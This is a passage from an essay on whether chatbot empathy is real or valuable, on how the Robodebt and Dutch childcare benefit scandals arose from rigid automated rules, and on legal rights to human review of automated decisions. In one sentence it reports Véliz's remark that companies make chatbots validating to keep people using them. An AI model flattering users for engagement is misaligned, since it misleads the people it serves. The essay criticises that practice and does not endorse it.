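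Coeckelbergh took the most radical position, in a 2010 argument about robots. He accepted that robots have no emotions and that one which merely followed rules would be dangerous. But he pointed out that people can't see into one another's minds either, and that they treat each other as moral beings because of how others look, speak and behave. He argued that if a robot learned to appear emotional and fully moral, we could hardly demand more from it than we demand from each other. He called such robots "quasi-moral".

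Coeckelbergh is right that human morality depends on appearances, but people also rely on background knowledge. When a neighbour's voice shakes, I think she is upset partly because I know she is built much as I am and my own voice shakes when I am upset. A chatbot learned its sympathetic phrases from people who were often sympathetic, which explains the phrases whether or not it feels anything. The same appearance is therefore weaker evidence of feeling in a chatbot than in a person. Coeckelbergh could reply that what we know about a thing's origins is part of how it appears to us, and the label experiments would support him. But he would then have to accept that machines don't yet appear to most people as humans do.

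Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue in "In principle obstacles for empathic AI" (2022) that better technology won't give AI the empathy patients need from a doctor. They think a doctor's emotional engagement directs her attention to what the illness means to her patients and helps them trust her with what they would otherwise keep back. An AI can work out that a patient is afraid, but it can't feel anything in response, so it can't engage with patients in this way. They also think that offering patients an imitation would be wrong as well as ineffective.

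Festor and colleagues present their results as support for this argument, because the AI's advice scored higher than the human advice on understanding and on the wish to help, but not on shared feeling. But this support is weak, since the human advice didn't score higher on shared feeling either. Readers could detect no more of it in people, who have feelings, than in a program that may have none. Montemayor and colleagues need evidence that patients disclose more, or that doctors notice more, when the doctor actually feels something. The finding that chatbots rarely ask questions would support their argument if it were also true in real consultations. Evidence about disclosure may count against it, because Ovsyannikova and colleagues observe that some people tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a doctor.

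In "In praise of empathic AI" (2024), Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom start from what the recipient gets. Human empathy is scarce, tiring to give and biased towards people like oneself, which was Bloom's complaint in *Against Empathy*. A chatbot can respond to anybody at any hour and doesn't burn out. Wenger and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that essay, add that it may be more useful to ask whether the person feels comforted and cared for than whether the empathy is real.

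This is a good argument for letting a frightened person use a chatbot at three in the morning, but a poor argument about regard, because regard concerns how the giver weighs the person's interests, and the recipient can be wrong about that. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, gives the example of a parent, whose empathy has value whether or not the child believes in it. If so, neither the low ratings that follow an AI label nor the high ratings without one prove whether the machine's empathy has value.

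In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton suggests an explanation for the high ratings. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guess a cow's weight, their average is usually more accurate than most of the individual guesses. He thinks a language model similarly averages what countless people have written to comfort one another, which removes the clumsiness of any single person. He calls the result a synthesis of human empathy. If he is right, some human regard did go into the words, but it was meant for people other than the one now receiving them.

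Véliz drew a harder conclusion at a Harvard event in April 2026, reported in Harvard Gazette's *If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring*: even calling chatbots empathic is a mistake, because what they produce is a simulation and "there's no one who cares about you" behind the screen. This follows from her moral zombie argument and is only as strong as that argument. Two of her other remarks don't depend on it and would still be true if chatbots had feelings. The first is that companies make chatbots validating because it keeps people using them, whereas other humans disagree, get bored and let you know it, which she considers healthy. The second is that when a medical chatbot gets something wrong, it is hard to find anyone to hold accountable.

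### An income divided by twenty-six

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked whether people on welfare had earned more than they reported, and its central rule was arithmetic. Nobody involved complained about simulated empathy, because the scheme's letters contained none.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. Robodebt divided the annual total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 fortnights gives A$1,000. The system would count that as unreported income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and would calculate a debt.

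Officials had used averages before, but mainly as a reason to look into a case, which often meant asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the person had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If she didn't answer or couldn't find them, the department used the average. This let the department go from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The averaging was accurate for people with a steady wage all year and least accurate for casual workers, students and people who had been ill or between jobs, who are also most likely to need benefits. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

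The process took almost no account of hardship. The calculation needed two numbers, and neither changed if a person was depressed, homeless or unable to use the website. The first letters didn't give the phone number of the team that dealt with the debts. If somebody had set a vulnerability indicator for a person, it could lead to gentler treatment.

### All or nothing

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a stricter rule and less automation than people often suppose. The state paid most of a family's childcare costs in advance, and parents had to pay the rest. If a parent could not show that she had paid her whole share, the tax office treated her as entitled to nothing. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all €12,000.

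Some parents lost their payments only because they had used a childcare agency that was under suspicion, since the tax office stopped payments to all of the agency's customers. Parents who officials decided had acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan, which made it hardest for those with the largest debts to repay them. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down.

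An algorithm helped choose whom to check by giving applications a risk score. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Many victims had low incomes or a migrant background. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, at the end of that year, and the government resigned a month later.

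Here officials did not take hardship into account because the law contained no hardship clause, a provision that lets officials depart from a rule when the result would be grossly unfair. Officials who saw that a family would be ruined said they had no power to do otherwise. The highest administrative court agreed with them for years, but in October 2019 it changed its mind and held that the same law had always given officials the option of reclaiming only part of the money.

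### Where the fault lay

The formal logic was not at fault in either scandal. Robodebt's computers divided correctly, and "no full proof of payment, therefore no entitlement" is valid reasoning if one accepts the rule behind it.

The premises were the more obvious problem, though they failed in different ways. Robodebt assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight, which anyone who has worked irregular shifts knows is false. The Dutch rule made a moral mistake rather than a factual one, because it gave a missing €200 the same weight as a missing €12,000. A logic-driven system with better premises would have avoided both mistakes, and writing those premises takes no great moral insight. For example, a rule could require someone to check a disputed debt before anyone collects it, or require a repayment to be in proportion to the shortfall.

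Formal processing still did some of the damage, because it applied one bad premise to hundreds of thousands of cases and removed the clerk who used to phone the employer. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand would have heard within a day or two from someone who had been out of work for half the year, and might have begun to doubt the method.

That last point has limits, because many people were involved. Dutch officials handled many of the files themselves, and judges with normal human capacities read the parents' appeals and rejected them. Some officials did notice the problems. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, advised in a memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The same year, Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance in Australia, wrote to the head of her department about what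 the scheme there was doing to people. Government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the scheme continued until a court case in 2019.

Feeling was present in both systems. Where it helped, it led people such as Palmen and Taylor to re-examine the rule's effects. But neither of them could change the rule, and the people who could were looking at projected savings. A minister who reads that a measure will recover a billion dollars has no particular person to imagine, whereas Batson's participants could picture one sick child.

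The premises, and the people who kept them after learning what was wrong, are therefore most to blame. The machines bear little of the blame, but they aren't a model to follow either. A logic-driven system would have kept applying the averaging rule indefinitely, and it would not have written Taylor's letter unless someone had included a premise about when to doubt the other premises.

### The right to a human being

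Many legal systems respond to this danger by promising people human involvement in decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

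In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to credit scoring. The German agency SCHUFA produced the scores, and lenders decided whom to refuse. The court held that the score itself can count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise a bank could avoid the rule by having an employee formally approve the result.

The rules have loosened in England, where the woman lives. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that allow most automated decisions, as long as people can comment on them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records, remain more restricted. This gives organisations an incentive to ignore her illness, since a system that considers it faces stricter conditions.

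These laws let the woman put her case to someone who has to answer it, which is close to what Darwall meant by respect. They don't mention empathy, but they do assume that a human reviewer will bring something the system lacks. That might be the ability to see that a payment to an elderly man is support for a father, or simply a willingness to be moved by the fact. Under European guidance, the reviewer's involvement must be more than token, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

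It is doubtful that reviewers live up to this. Ben Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. They tend to defer to the algorithm or overrule it in the wrong cases, so having a human involved can make a bad system look safe. Article 22 would also have done little for the Dutch parents whose files a human official had handled, because it applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

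The right may have a better justification than the reviewer's warmth. Some of Rubin's participants waited just so that a person would read what had happened to them. The woman might want that too, and she might also want a reader who could lose their job, or at least a night's sleep, for ignoring her. A machine could read more attentively without facing either consequence.

The reviewer would need time, the power to pause the card debt, and access to more than the system's summary for the right to help her much. If the screen shows only a score and a figure for spare income, even a kind reviewer will see a customer who can afford to pay. The reviewer would have to ring her and ask where the money goes.
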